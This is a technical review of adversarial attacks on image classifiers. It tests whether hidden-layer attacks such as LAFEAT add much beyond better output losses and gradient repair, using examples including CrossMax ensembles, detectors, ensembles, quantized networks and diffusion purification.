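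The ensemble closes nearly two thirds of the gap between AutoAttack and LAFEAT on feature scattering, a little under half on sensible adversarial learning, and none of it on adversarial interpolation. LAFEAT has the lowest score on all six networks, so hidden features may still make a real contribution. The comparison also shows that some of LAFEAT's lead over AutoAttack is due to AutoAttack's choice of losses.

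Ma and colleagues report 52.51% for their ensemble on TRADES, against 52.98% for LAFEAT, but the lower figure doesn't mean the ensemble is stronger, because Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT with a limit of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. AutoAttack's score on the same network falls from 53.08% at 0.031 to 52.54% at 8/255, which is more than the difference between the two attacks.

The two sets of AutoAttack scores come from separate runs and differ by only about 0.03 points, so LAFEAT's lead of around 0.1 points on ordinary defended models, though very small, is probably not due to chance.

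### LAFEAT without its hidden layer

Yu and colleagues measured the contribution of hidden features directly by removing them from the attack and leaving everything else in place. They tested this on two networks they had adversarially trained themselves. On the network with ordinary adversarial training, LAFEAT lowered accuracy by 6.01 points more than PGD did, and it achieved 5.85 of those points (97%) without hidden features. Adding hidden features fooled the network on 16 more images out of 10,000. On the network with extra classifiers on its hidden layers, it fooled the network on 24 more.

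A later paper on floating-point errors provides much the same comparison on published defences, although its purpose was different. Yu and Xu ran 100 steps of PGD with their rescaled loss, MIFPE, and they kept LAFEAT's momentum and its schedule of shrinking steps. This is LAFEAT with β = 0, without the separate targets or the search over β. Twelve of the networks they attacked have the same accuracy on unaltered images as networks in the LAFEAT benchmark. Here are five of them:

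| Defence | Rescaled loss at the output, 100 steps | LAFEAT, up to 6,000 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.09% | 59.97% | 0.12 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 53.85% | 53.68% | 0.17 |
| TRADES | 53.22% | 52.98% | 0.24 |
| Neural level sets | 40.06% | 39.81% | 0.25 |
| MART | 56.88% | 56.13% | 0.75 |

MART has the largest difference of the twelve, and the average is about 0.35 points. The hidden layer, the separate targets and up to 59 additional runs together produce that difference, so the hidden layer's own contribution to the full attack can't be larger than the difference itself, apart from chance variation between runs.

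Neural level sets was one of the seven defences that Yu and colleagues used to argue that PGD fails because it ignores hidden features. When Yu and Xu changed only the loss, robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 79.79% to 40.06%, slightly below AutoAttack's 40.22%. Using the same loss in AutoAttack lowered its score to 39.89%, which differs from LAFEAT's by eight images in 10,000. Rescaling the logits therefore closes almost all of the gap between standard PGD and LAFEAT on this network. (The caption to Yu and Xu's figures names TRADES, but they match the results for neural level sets elsewhere in the paper.)

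Yunrui Yu is the first author of both papers. In a 2025 follow-up, Yu and colleagues again attribute the overestimates to floating-point error. They list LAFEAT among the strategies that reduce the overestimates without explaining their root causes. This is a considerable change from blaming the "model-holistic" nature of PGD. However, Yu and Xu also say that floating-point error is not the only cause, and they still cite LAFEAT as evidence that hidden features can improve white-box attacks.

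Neither comparison covers the models on which LAFEAT beat AutoAttack by the widest margin. Yu and Xu's twelve networks don't include stylised adversarial defence, adversarial interpolation or manifold regularisation, where LAFEAT led by more than a point. For those defences, the best evidence is LAFEAT's own test of its separate parts.

### Sixteen combinations of four tactics

Yu and colleagues broke LAFEAT into four tactics: the hidden layer, the surrogate loss that rescales the logits, the shrinking steps and the separate targets. They ran all 16 combinations on 14 defences and counted how many times each beat AutoAttack.

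| Other tactics in use | Output only | With a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Surrogate loss | 0 | 4 |
| Shrinking steps | 1 | 5 |
| Separate targets | 2 | 7 |
| Surrogate loss and separate targets | 2 | 7 |
| Shrinking steps and separate targets | 3 | 7 |
| Surrogate loss and shrinking steps | 5 | 8 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

Adding a hidden layer gains between three and five wins in every row. Yu and colleagues also measured the average fall in accuracy, and report that adding hidden features to a combination always had a greater effect than adding any other tactic. This is good evidence that the hidden layer helps, and it's more consistent than the evidence for the surrogate loss, which adds no wins unless the steps also shrink.

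The bottom row gives less support to the claim that an attack must use the network's hidden layers. Attacking only the output, LAFEAT beat AutoAttack on nine of the 14 defences with the other three tactics. Removing the hidden layer from the full attack therefore reduced its wins by five, compared with six for removing the separate targets and seven for removing either the surrogate loss or the shrinking steps. By this count, removing the hidden layer weakened the full attack least.

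The average accuracy gives a different ranking because it depends mostly on seven of the 14 defences, the ones from the single-layer experiment, where PGD was nearly useless. According to the benchmark scores, these seven account for about 93% of the combined fall in accuracy from PGD to LAFEAT. A tactic that makes PGD effective on them gets a large average gain whatever its effect on the other seven. The number of wins, by contrast, ignores the size of each lead, so a lead of ten images on TRADES counts as much as a lead of 226 on stylised adversarial defence.

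Hidden features can be the best addition in this test and still add only 16 images to a good attack, because different tactics can fix the same problem. Suppose PGD misses 400 images because the output's gradient has vanished. Rescaling the logits might recover 380 of them, using a hidden layer 390, and doing both 395. The hidden layer would then be the better addition to plain PGD, but it would add only 15 images to an attack that already rescales the logits.

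The two remedies plausibly overlap, since both can restore a gradient that has vanished. Using the hidden layer may still help more than the other remaining tactics, even when all of them add little. The controlled comparison measures how much it adds, which its rank as the largest addition does not show.

The hidden-layer tactic also includes the search over β, so it adds runs as well as features. Yu and colleagues do not report a version that spends the same number of runs on random restarts at the output, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the features from that of the repeated attempts. The search does seem necessary once the hidden layer is in use. They varied β from 0 to 0.9 on feature scattering, neural level sets and prototype conformity loss, and found that different defences needed different values.

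### Speed and computing cost

Using hidden features in an attack might be worthwhile even if it finds few additional errors, as long as it finds the same ones sooner. Yu and colleagues tested this on four defences, including TRADES and neural level sets. They ran untargeted LAFEAT ten times for 100 steps, each time with its own β, starting with 0.5. For comparison, they ran Auto-PGD with the DLR loss ten times for 100 steps and PGD once for 1,000. LAFEAT was the strongest attack on all four models and often reached a given success rate orders of magnitude sooner.

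However, LAFEAT used its own surrogate loss in this comparison as well as a hidden layer. Yu and Xu later tested that loss alone against cross-entropy, the margin and DLR, all at the output, on TRADES and one other defence. They again found that it was often orders of magnitude faster, so the loss could explain much of LAFEAT's speed. The LAFEAT comparison also used the untargeted DLR attack rather than the stronger targeted form that AutoAttack uses.

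LAFEAT needs at most 6,000 forward passes per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack, but the comparison is less favourable to LAFEAT if we also count backward passes. Every LAFEAT step needs a backward pass to compute the gradient, whereas up to 5,000 of AutoAttack's forward passes come from Square Attack, which needs no backward passes. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, LAFEAT's worst case becomes 12,000 passes and AutoAttack's at most 11,600.

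Most of AutoAttack's budget also goes into attacks that add very little on ordinary defended models. Croce and Hein report the score of each component separately, and four of their networks also appear in the LAFEAT benchmark:

| Defence | Targeted DLR alone | All of AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with extra unlabelled images | 59.54% | 59.53% | 59.42% |
| Pre-training | 54.94% | 54.92% | 54.80% |
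| Early stopping | 53.43% | 53.42% | 53.34% |
| Robustness library | 49.32% | 49.25% | 49.11% |

The targeted DLR attack takes 900 steps and comes within 0.21 points of LAFEAT on all four, so an evaluator with limited compute would lose little by using it alone on a model of this kind. It does worse on defences with imbalanced gradients. In Ma and colleagues' tests on feature scattering, sensible adversarial learning and adversarial interpolation, it left accuracy 1.3 to 2.6 points higher than LAFEAT did.

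LAFEAT's count of 6,000 also leaves out the training of the auxiliary classifiers. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), which proposes a rival attack, accepts that LAFEAT evaluates robustness more reliably but calls its time and memory demands "unacceptable", because the attacker must train new modules for every defended model. The 2025 follow-up by Yu and colleagues likewise says that strategies such as AutoAttack and LAFEAT often need substantial computation.

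Calling the extra computation "unacceptable" seems too strong for a full benchmark. For TRADES, the released code trains the auxiliary classifiers for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which takes five million forward passes through the frozen network if the attacker trains them all together. Spread over 10,000 test images, that is 500 passes per image, a modest addition to a worst case of 6,000. But with only 1,000 test images, the training adds 5,000 passes per image, and an evaluator who compares many versions of a model during development would have to retrain the classifiers for each version. Changing the loss at the output requires no such training.

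### Pruned networks

Yu and colleagues draw a further conclusion from attacks on four compressed networks with the same architecture but different shares of their weights removed by pruning. Pruning sets most of a network's weights to zero to save memory and computing time. The pruning method, HYDRA, chooses which weights to remove while trying to preserve robustness.

| Weights removed | Reported robust accuracy | LAFEAT | Difference | Unaltered images |
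|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.2% | 53.94% | 3.26 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 55.2% | 51.68% | 3.52 | 83.7% |
| 95% | 54.2% | 49.87% | 4.33 | 82.7% |
| 99% | 47.3% | 42.73% | 4.57 | 75.6% |

The reported figures come from 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts. The difference grows as the network loses more weights, and it grows faster as a share of the reported accuracy, from 5.7% to 9.7%. Yu and colleagues infer that whole-model attacks may overestimate the robustness of compressed models.

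The results support the narrower conclusion that this PGD test overestimates the robustness of heavily pruned networks more than that of unpruned ones. PGD and LAFEAT differ in their loss, step sizes, momentum and use of hidden layers, and any of these differences could matter more after pruning. Yu and colleagues don't report AutoAttack's scores on these four networks or LAFEAT's scores without the hidden layer.

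The main benchmark's results for a larger HYDRA network suggest what such a comparison might find. PGD left the network with 59.98% accuracy, AutoAttack with 57.14% and LAFEAT with 57.02%, so AutoAttack achieved 96% of LAFEAT's improvement over PGD without using hidden features. One 100-step run of PGD with the rescaled loss lowered accuracy to 57.38%. Pruned networks could behave differently, and one network at each level of pruning is too few to establish a trend. Still, there is no evidence here that evaluating compressed models requires attacking their hidden layers.

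### A new classifier on the last features

None of the published comparisons shows whether LAFEAT's remaining lead comes from the earlier layer's gradient, the newly trained classifier or the additional search paths.

A better experiment would train a new linear classifier on the same features that the defended model's output layer receives. The attacker would mix the new classifier's logits with the model's own and run the usual search over β. This version has a new classifier and the additional paths, but it doesn't bypass any of the network's blocks. Another version would attack only the model's own logits and use the same number of runs for random restarts.

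If the new classifier on the last features did as well as LAFEAT, the problem would lie in the output layer, and the hidden layers wouldn't explain LAFEAT's lead. If random restarts did as well, the lead would come from repeated attempts. Only a remaining advantage for the earlier layer would support the argument that attackers must use the hidden layers.

The single-layer experiment comes close to this control because Yu and colleagues attacked the last residual block, among others, through an auxiliary classifier. But they compared this attack only with ordinary PGD, and they didn't mix the two sets of logits.

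It would be best to run the full comparison on the defences where LAFEAT beat AutoAttack by more than a percentage point, because they have more additional errors to explain. Stylised adversarial defence has 226, while TRADES has only ten.

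## When must an attack address hidden components?

On most of the defences in the LAFEAT benchmark, an attacker could find nearly all the known errors without using the hidden layers. But some defended models combine several internal parts to make their final decision, such as predictions from different layers or the output of a detector, and an attack that fools only one of those parts fails. Others have a component between the image and the output that blocks the gradient, so the attacker needs a way round it.

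An attack must include every component that contributes to the decision. If a defence blocks the gradient, repairing it may be enough for an ordinary loss at the output to work again. A single defence can have both problems, which makes it easy to credit a gain to attacking the hidden layers when it came from repairing the gradient.

### A classifier that combines its layers' predictions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that uses hidden layers' predictions in its final output. They fine-tuned a ResNet152 on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear classifier on the features of each intermediate layer, much as LAFEAT does with its auxiliary classifiers. When they attacked the network's final output, the intermediate classifiers mostly still gave the right answer, except in the last few layers. Attacks on an early or middle layer's classifier mainly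 fooled classifiers at similar depths. They called this pattern adversarial layer de-correlation and concluded that it would be hard for one image to fool all the layers at once.

Their defence first turns the image into four versions, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, and stacks the versions into a single input. A rule called CrossMax then combines the intermediate classifiers' logits. If z_lc is layer l's logit for class c, CrossMax computes

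a_lc = z_lc − (layer l's largest logit)

b_lc = a_lc − (the largest a for class c in any layer)

score_c = the third-largest b_lc across the layers.

The aim is to stop any one layer from deciding the result by being very confident.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such models and tested them with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, at the usual limit of 8/255. Without adversarial training, they reported a robust accuracy of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The best models in the public ranking at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. With light adversarial training, their figures rose to 78.13% and 51.28%. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four points. In a single model, combining the layers raised robust accuracy from 41.44% to 53.12% on CIFAR-10, and from 25.00% to 46.29% on CIFAR-100.

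De-correlation gives only limited support for the defence. An attack aimed at one layer's classifier isn't designed to fool the others, so the experiment doesn't show that an attack aimed at all of them would fail. The pattern also doesn't hold in every network. In LAFEAT's single-layer experiment, images made by attacking an early block often fooled the whole defended model.

### Why CrossMax misleads gradient attacks

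AutoAttack maximises losses on the final scores, which depend on the intermediate layers, so its objective already includes every layer. It misses weaknesses because of the gradient that CrossMax returns.

The two subtractions simplify. Write a₍₁₎ and a₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest values of a_lc for one class. Then

score_c = a₍₃₎ − a₍₁₎,

which is never positive. The score measures how closely the class's third-best layer matches its best one. It doesn't measure how highly the layers rate the class. Take four layers and three classes, with these values after the first subtraction:

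| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | −3 | −5 |
| Layer 4 | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Final score | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Three layers rank the true class, "cat", first, so its final score is exactly 0, and small changes to the image do not change it. The attacker therefore gets no gradient for lowering that score, even if one of those layers is close to ranking another class first.

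The rivals' gradients are also misleading. Layer 4 already ranks "dog" first, so its value for "dog" stays at 0 under small changes, and the score for "dog" depends on layer 2 alone. A gradient step that raises this score therefore doesn't take layers 1 and 3 into account. The gradient for "ship" points partly in the wrong direction, because it raises the score both by raising layer 3's value and by lowering the value in layer 1 or 2, where the value for "ship" is highest. "Ship" has a better final score than "dog" because its values are similarly low in every layer, so cross-entropy gives it about 2.7 times as much weight. An attack on the average of the layers' logits avoids these problems because it lowers "cat" and raises "dog" in every layer and gives "ship" very little weight.

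### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, trained the defence with its released code and attacked it again. To check whether the original attack was strong enough to trust, they first replaced the network's final layer with one trained so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random transformations fixed, though a large local minimum remained.

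The attack starts with 500 steps of ordinary PGD. The next stage crafts images on a copy of the model that replaces CrossMax with the mean of the layers' logits, then tests them on the real defence. To handle the randomness, the attack uses expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over several random versions of the input before each step. The last stage adds more steps and more averaging, and replaces cross-entropy with a margin-type loss.

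| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With the mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With the further changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The second attack is Auto-PGD with the same two fixes. It also starts with three times the permitted perturbation and reduces it to the permitted limit during the run. All figures are averages over ten runs on 100 test images.

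Removing CrossMax lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 points, more than any other single change. On CIFAR-100, removing it lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, slightly less than the 13.3-point gap between AutoAttack and long PGD. Images crafted on the averaged model also reached a higher loss on the real defence than images crafted directly on that defence. These gains came from repairing the gradient. The failed attacks had also targeted a score computed from all the layers, but CrossMax and the random transformations kept them from following its gradient.

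The first version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported a robust accuracy near zero. The attack ran in several rounds, and each round measured the perturbation limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the perturbation grew from about 8/255 after one round to 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three. With the default of 20 rounds, the perturbation could reach 160/255. One of the published attack images had a plainly visible perturbation of 83/255, roughly ten times the limit. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the senior researcher on the team, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. The corrected version appeared in February 2025, with a separate program to test the saved images.

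Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence, which combines 54 layers, within the proper limit. He reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues measured 13.6%, which is consistent with Fort's result because the models and attacks differ and both figures are upper bounds. Both are far below the original 48%.

He also objects that some successful attacks change what people see. When a lecture audience chose from a short list of classes, they labelled an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model had. If many attacks were like this, it would be unfair to count them as the model's errors. But two images aren't enough to tell how common such attacks are, and when Zhang and colleagues inspected their own adversarial images, they found that some of the changes resembled the target class and others didn't.

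### Detectors that read hidden features

A detector tries to recognise adversarial images and reject them. An attack on such a system succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong answer and the detector accepts the image. If D(x′) is the detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold for rejection, the attacker needs D(x′) ≤ τ as well as an error, and can maximise

L(f(x′), y) − λ · D(x′),

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. An attack on the classifier's output alone ignores half of the decision.

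*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) combines an adversarially trained classifier with a detector of this kind. Small encoder networks compress the features of early layers, and the detector finds the ten training images with the nearest compressed features. It rejects the image if too many of the ten belong to a class other than the predicted one. The table gives results for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. PGD and the adaptive attack both had a limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

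| Attack | Accuracy of the classifier alone | Robustness with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 3.24% | 99.41% |
| PGD | 22.59% | 79.69% |
| Attack designed for the detector | 28.89% | 51.32% |

The ranking of the attacks reverses when the detector is included. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the classifier most often but the full defence least often. It searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so its images probably keep features close to those of the original class, and the detector checks for this mismatch between features and predicted class. The attack designed for the detector fooled the classifier least often but did by far the most damage to the full defence.

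Recent detectors have the same weakness. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) builds on the finding that adversarial changes tend to grow suddenly at one or two layers, while harmless changes such as cropping grow more evenly. Its method trains small networks on ordinary images to reconstruct each hidden layer's features from those of the last hidden layer. Large reconstruction errors concentrated in a few layers raise the suspicion score. A second test slightly transforms the image and compares how much the prediction and the hidden features change.

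The combined detector was nearly perfect against standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. It gave a random AutoAttack image a higher score than a random ordinary image 99.99% of the time. Yun and colleagues then used PGD to lower the detector's score while raising the classifier's loss, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. With the detector's threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, the system resisted this attack on only 20.7% to 23.4% of the images that the classifier had originally got right, depending on λ.

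The two aims conflict. On 99.8% of the 1,000 adversarial images examined, the direction that raised the classification loss pointed partly against the direction that lowered the reconstruction test's score. The detector therefore makes the attack harder, but far less so than the standard tests suggested. The result also depends on the type of joint attack. Orthogonal-PGD, which tries to make progress on one aim without undoing the other, left 33.7%, so relying on it alone would have overrated the system by more than ten percentage points. The same attack reduced four older detectors to 0%, including DLA, which had kept 62.6% when the limit was 0.01.

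Here the attack improved because its objective included the hidden detector. The attackers also had to repair the gradient at one step of the detector, because that step compares scores with a stored list and has no useful slope. But even a perfect gradient for the classifier alone would have left the detector out.

Combining this detector with an adversarially trained classifier produced a much higher figure, 93.3% to 93.6%, under the same kind of attack. This figure deserves suspicion because the best CIFAR-10 classifier in RobustBench still correctly classifies, under attack, only about 80% of the images it originally gets right, and detectors have repeatedly proved weaker than they first appeared. Yun and colleagues list restarts and stronger joint optimisation as future work.

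An experiment in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) casts doubt on how much hidden features themselves protect a classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network, the verifier, to check a fixed classifier. During training, they use typical patterns of hidden activations, called signatures, to create difficult adversarial images. After training, the system no longer uses the signatures and rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed the signatures from training as well, most of the protection remained. That protection came from training the verifier on attacks aimed at both networks, and the signatures mainly improved accuracy on unaltered images.

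When PGD targeted both the CIFAR-10 classifier and the verifier, 57.2% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Auto-PGD and a refined form of AutoAttack gave almost the same figure, though the verifier had not been trained on either. Under an attack that limits the total squared change to the image instead of the change to each pixel value, 95.6% got past the verifier. An attacker can target this verifier along with the classifier using only the two networks' outputs, because the final decision doesn't use hidden features.

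### Channels weighted by auxiliary classifiers

Some defences use auxiliary classifiers to control what the later layers receive. Channel-wise activation suppression (CAS) attaches one to a hidden layer and uses it to estimate how important each channel is. The network then scales down the less important channels before passing the features on. An attacker who fools the auxiliary classifier can make the network suppress the wrong channels.

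Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, tested CAS and proposed a variant of their own. Let p be the final prediction, pₗ the auxiliary prediction at layer l, and N the number of modified layers. Their attack maximises

L(p, y)/(1 + β) + β/((1 + β)N) · Σₗ L(pₗ, y).

They tried seven values of β and reported the lowest accuracy. The values ranged from 0, which uses only the final output, to infinity, which uses only the auxiliary classifiers. The mixture resembles LAFEAT's, except that these auxiliary classifiers are part of the model and help determine its prediction.

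The following figures are for a ResNet-18 with adversarial training, under 100 steps of PGD within the usual limit:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| No channel weighting | 44.72% | 45.81% |
| CAS | 43.22% | 43.75% |
| CIFS | 48.70% | 47.49% |

CAS appeared to improve robustness under most values of β, but when the attack targeted only CAS's auxiliary classifiers, the network was slightly less robust than one without CAS. Targeting a hidden component clearly made the attack stronger, since the attack on the final output used the same PGD and the same kind of loss.

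CIFS weights each channel by how much it supports the auxiliary classifier's top classes. When Yan and colleagues used only the top class, every image that fooled the auxiliary classifier also fooled the whole network, and robust accuracy was 47.24% whichever of the two they attacked. When they used the top two classes, the true class usually remained among those that set the weights. Attacking the auxiliary classifiers alone then left robust accuracy at 54.96%, while the best combined attack on both lowered it to 51.23%. Attacking only the hidden part is enough when the network's final prediction always follows it, but otherwise the attack must target both the hidden part and the final output.

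The apparent benefit of CIFS comes mostly from reduced overfitting rather than better features. The comparisons use each network at the end of training, when the ordinary network had overfitted. Its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 50.64% around epoch 75 to 46.62% by epoch 120. CIFS lost much less in the later epochs and finished at 51.23%. Stopping the ordinary network's training early would have achieved most of the same gain.

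### Ensembles of several networks

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, called sub-models. Many ensemble defences train the sub-models to have different gradients, in the hope that a change which fools one won't fool the rest. The sub-models' predictions are internal to the full system, so an attack on the combined prediction is a whole-model attack.

Attacking only the combined output can waste effort on sub-models that the image already fools. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) points out that, in a simple case with linear classifiers, such a sub-model still contributes its full share to the gradient, and that share can steer the search away from changes that would fool the others.

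LAFEAT cannot be applied to ensembles, according to its own creators. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, designed a separate attack for them. MORA gives each sub-model a weight based on how much the ensemble's margin would change if that sub-model's margin changed. When the ensemble averages probabilities, the weight for a sub-model that is still correct is

s_r(1 + s_y − s_r)/M,

where s_y is its probability for the true class, s_r its probability for the strongest rival, and M the number of sub-models. A sub-model that is already wrong gets a weight of zero.

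Suppose one sub-model gives the true class a probability of 0.999 and the rival 0.001, while another gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Ignoring the common factor 1/M, their weights are about 0.002 and 0.495, so MORA concentrates on the second, which is much easier to change. It adds the weighted logits to the ensemble's own output, after dividing each by its margin as LAFEAT does.

Yu and colleagues tested the same trained sub-models combined in three ways: by averaging probabilities, counting votes or averaging logits. Voting has no usable gradient, because a small change to the image usually changes no votes. The MORA attack replaces each vote with a sharpened softmax, which is close to 1 for the leading class and close to 0 for the others but still has a usable gradient. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four defences with five sub-models each, first under AutoAttack and then under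 MORA. The perturbation limit was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual limit.

| Defence | Average of probabilities | Voting | Average of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 2.18% → 0.67% | 10.13% → 0.62% | 0.97% → 0.89% |
| DVERGE | 43.29% → 39.50% | 39.20% → 34.46% | 49.66% → 49.59% |
| GAL | 23.90% → 16.05% | 20.82% → 12.25% | 20.24% → 19.40% |
| TRS | 13.20% → 12.47% | 10.30% → 8.38% | 15.90% → 15.82% |

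MORA's lead over AutoAttack depends on how the ensemble combines its sub-models. Across all the tested ensembles at this limit, with three, five or eight sub-models, the lead reaches 10.0 points with averaged probabilities and 11.2 with voting, but never exceeds 0.84 points with averaged logits. If conflicting gradients between the sub-models were the main obstacle, MORA should beat AutoAttack under all three rules, because the sub-models are the same. Averaging logits involves no softmax that can saturate and no votes that block the gradient. MORA's advantage therefore comes mostly from repairing the gradient, which it does by accessing the individual sub-models.

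MORA's weights add a separate benefit. Without them, MORA progressed faster at first on ensembles that average probabilities, but stalled after about ten steps, while the full attack kept improving. On adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles with a limit of 0.03, MORA's lead over AutoAttack was at most 0.1 points with averaged probabilities and between 1.3 and 1.7 points with voting. Those sub-models are less likely to be extremely confident, so MORA may have less to correct.

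Choosing a sub-model at random creates a different mismatch between attack and defence. One defence picks between two classifiers for each image, but its original evaluation attacked a weighted mixture of their logits, which the defence never uses. The attack needed to account for both classifiers' separate answers. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) adapted it in this way and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60.72% to 37.37%. A single adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored 45.08% under 20 steps of PGD.

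### Replacing a component that blocks the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking, in which a defence deprives an attacker of useful gradients. Shattered gradients come from operations with no derivative or a misleading one, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from randomness, which makes each gradient differ from the last. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large as they pass back through the computation.

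For shattered gradients, they introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write the defended model as g(t(h(x))), where t is the component that blocks the gradient. The attacker picks a smooth function s that behaves roughly like t. The forward pass still uses the real t, so the attack always measures the real model's loss. In the backward pass, the attacker uses

J_h(x)ᵀ · J_s(u)ᵀ · ∇L, with u = h(x),

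where J_s is the table of slopes of s, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to t's output.

Suppose t rounds a hidden feature u to the nearest tenth and the margin is 0.5 − 2·t(u). At u = 0.12, the margin is 0.3. A small increase in u leaves t(u) at 0.1, so the true slope is zero and PGD stops. The attacker can use s(u) = u as the stand-in for t(u), which gives the margin a slope of −2, so PGD raises u. Once u passes 0.25, t(u) becomes 0.3 and the margin falls to −0.1, so the attack succeeds on the unmodified model.

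A LAFEAT-style auxiliary classifier on h(x) would also avoid the blocked component, but BPDA keeps the model's own output as the objective and needs no training if there is an obvious, suitable substitute for that component. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a mean, which is a cruder substitution because they ran the whole attack on the averaged model and applied the result to the real model only at the end. The attack would have failed if the two models had needed very different perturbations.

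### Networks with binary weights

Quantized networks restrict their weights, and sometimes their activations, to a few possible values to save memory and computing time. In the extreme case, every weight is either −1 or 1. Quantized networks can appear robust without any defensive training. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) ran 20 steps of PGD on a ResNet-18 with binary weights and measured 26.98% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Twenty random restarts lowered it to 17.91%. The same architecture with ordinary weights had 0% robust accuracy.

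The robustness wasn't real. Adversarial images made on the ordinary network fooled the binary one more often than images made with the binary network's own gradients, which is a common sign of gradient masking. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute the problem to poor signal propagation, meaning that information shrinks or grows too much on its way through the layers. They multiply all the logits by a positive number β. The gradient of the loss then becomes

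β · Jᵀ · (p(β) − y),

where J holds the slopes of the logits with respect to the image, p(β) the probabilities after scaling, and y is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

One method first sets β so that the singular values of βJ, the factors by which the matrix stretches changes in particular directions, average 1. It then lowers β if necessary to keep the true class's probability at least 0.01 below 1. Another method picks the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image. Either method reduced robust accuracy under PGD to 0.00% on all five CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights, including a VGG-16 that had scored 47.32%.

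This repair acted only at the output, although the diagnosis concerned the hidden layers. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so multiplying J by β can't change a step unless rounding has turned some slopes into zero. But β does change p(β) − y, which vanishes when the output saturates. PGD with the DLR loss also avoids saturation, and it too reached 0.00% on the ResNet-18 with binary weights.

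Networks with binary activations as well as binary weights were somewhat harder to attack. On one such ResNet-18, plain PGD reduced accuracy to 8.57%, PGD with DLR to 4.57%, and the best choice of β to 0.03%. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced it only to 21.45%, so a black-box check alone would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. None of the successful attacks needed a loss on a hidden layer.

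The logit scale β has to suit the network. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ordinary weights, setting β to 0.1 weakened PGD, raising the measured robust accuracy from 48.73% to 61.27%. A scale this small flattens the logits, and if they aren't saturated, this spreads the attack over many unlikely classes. The two better ways of choosing β gave robust accuracies of 47.17% and 48.54%.

### Attention scores and diffusion steps

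Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to decide how much each patch draws on the others. A patch first receives a score sⱼ for every patch j. A softmax then turns the scores into weights aⱼ that add up to 1. The slope of a weight with respect to its own score is

aⱼ(1 − aⱼ),

which is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or 1. If a patch has a weight of 0.001, its slope is only about 0.001, and a loss at the output receives very little information about how to raise its score.

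*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto et al., 2022) adds a loss on the attention scores before the softmax. The attacker may change one small area of the image by any amount, which is a different threat model from the l-infinity limit. The loss raises the scores that the rest of the image gives to that area, so attention shifts towards it. Placing the loss before the softmax strengthens a weak gradient. The loss also exploits the attention mechanism itself, because drawing attention to the altered area gives the attacker more influence over what the later layers compute.

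Diffusion purification puts a much longer computation in front of the classifier. It adds noise to the image, then removes the noise in many small steps, which is meant to remove any adversarial change as well. Attacking the whole system is hard because the attacker must backpropagate through all the steps, which takes a lot of memory, and because the noise differs on every run.

*DiffAttack* (2023) adds losses at intermediate purification steps. These losses push the partly cleaned images away from the states that the purifier should reconstruct, which supplies a gradient without going through the full chain of steps. DiffAttack also computes the chain in segments so that backpropagation fits in memory. An improvement over earlier attacks could therefore come from the intermediate losses, the better gradient calculation or both.

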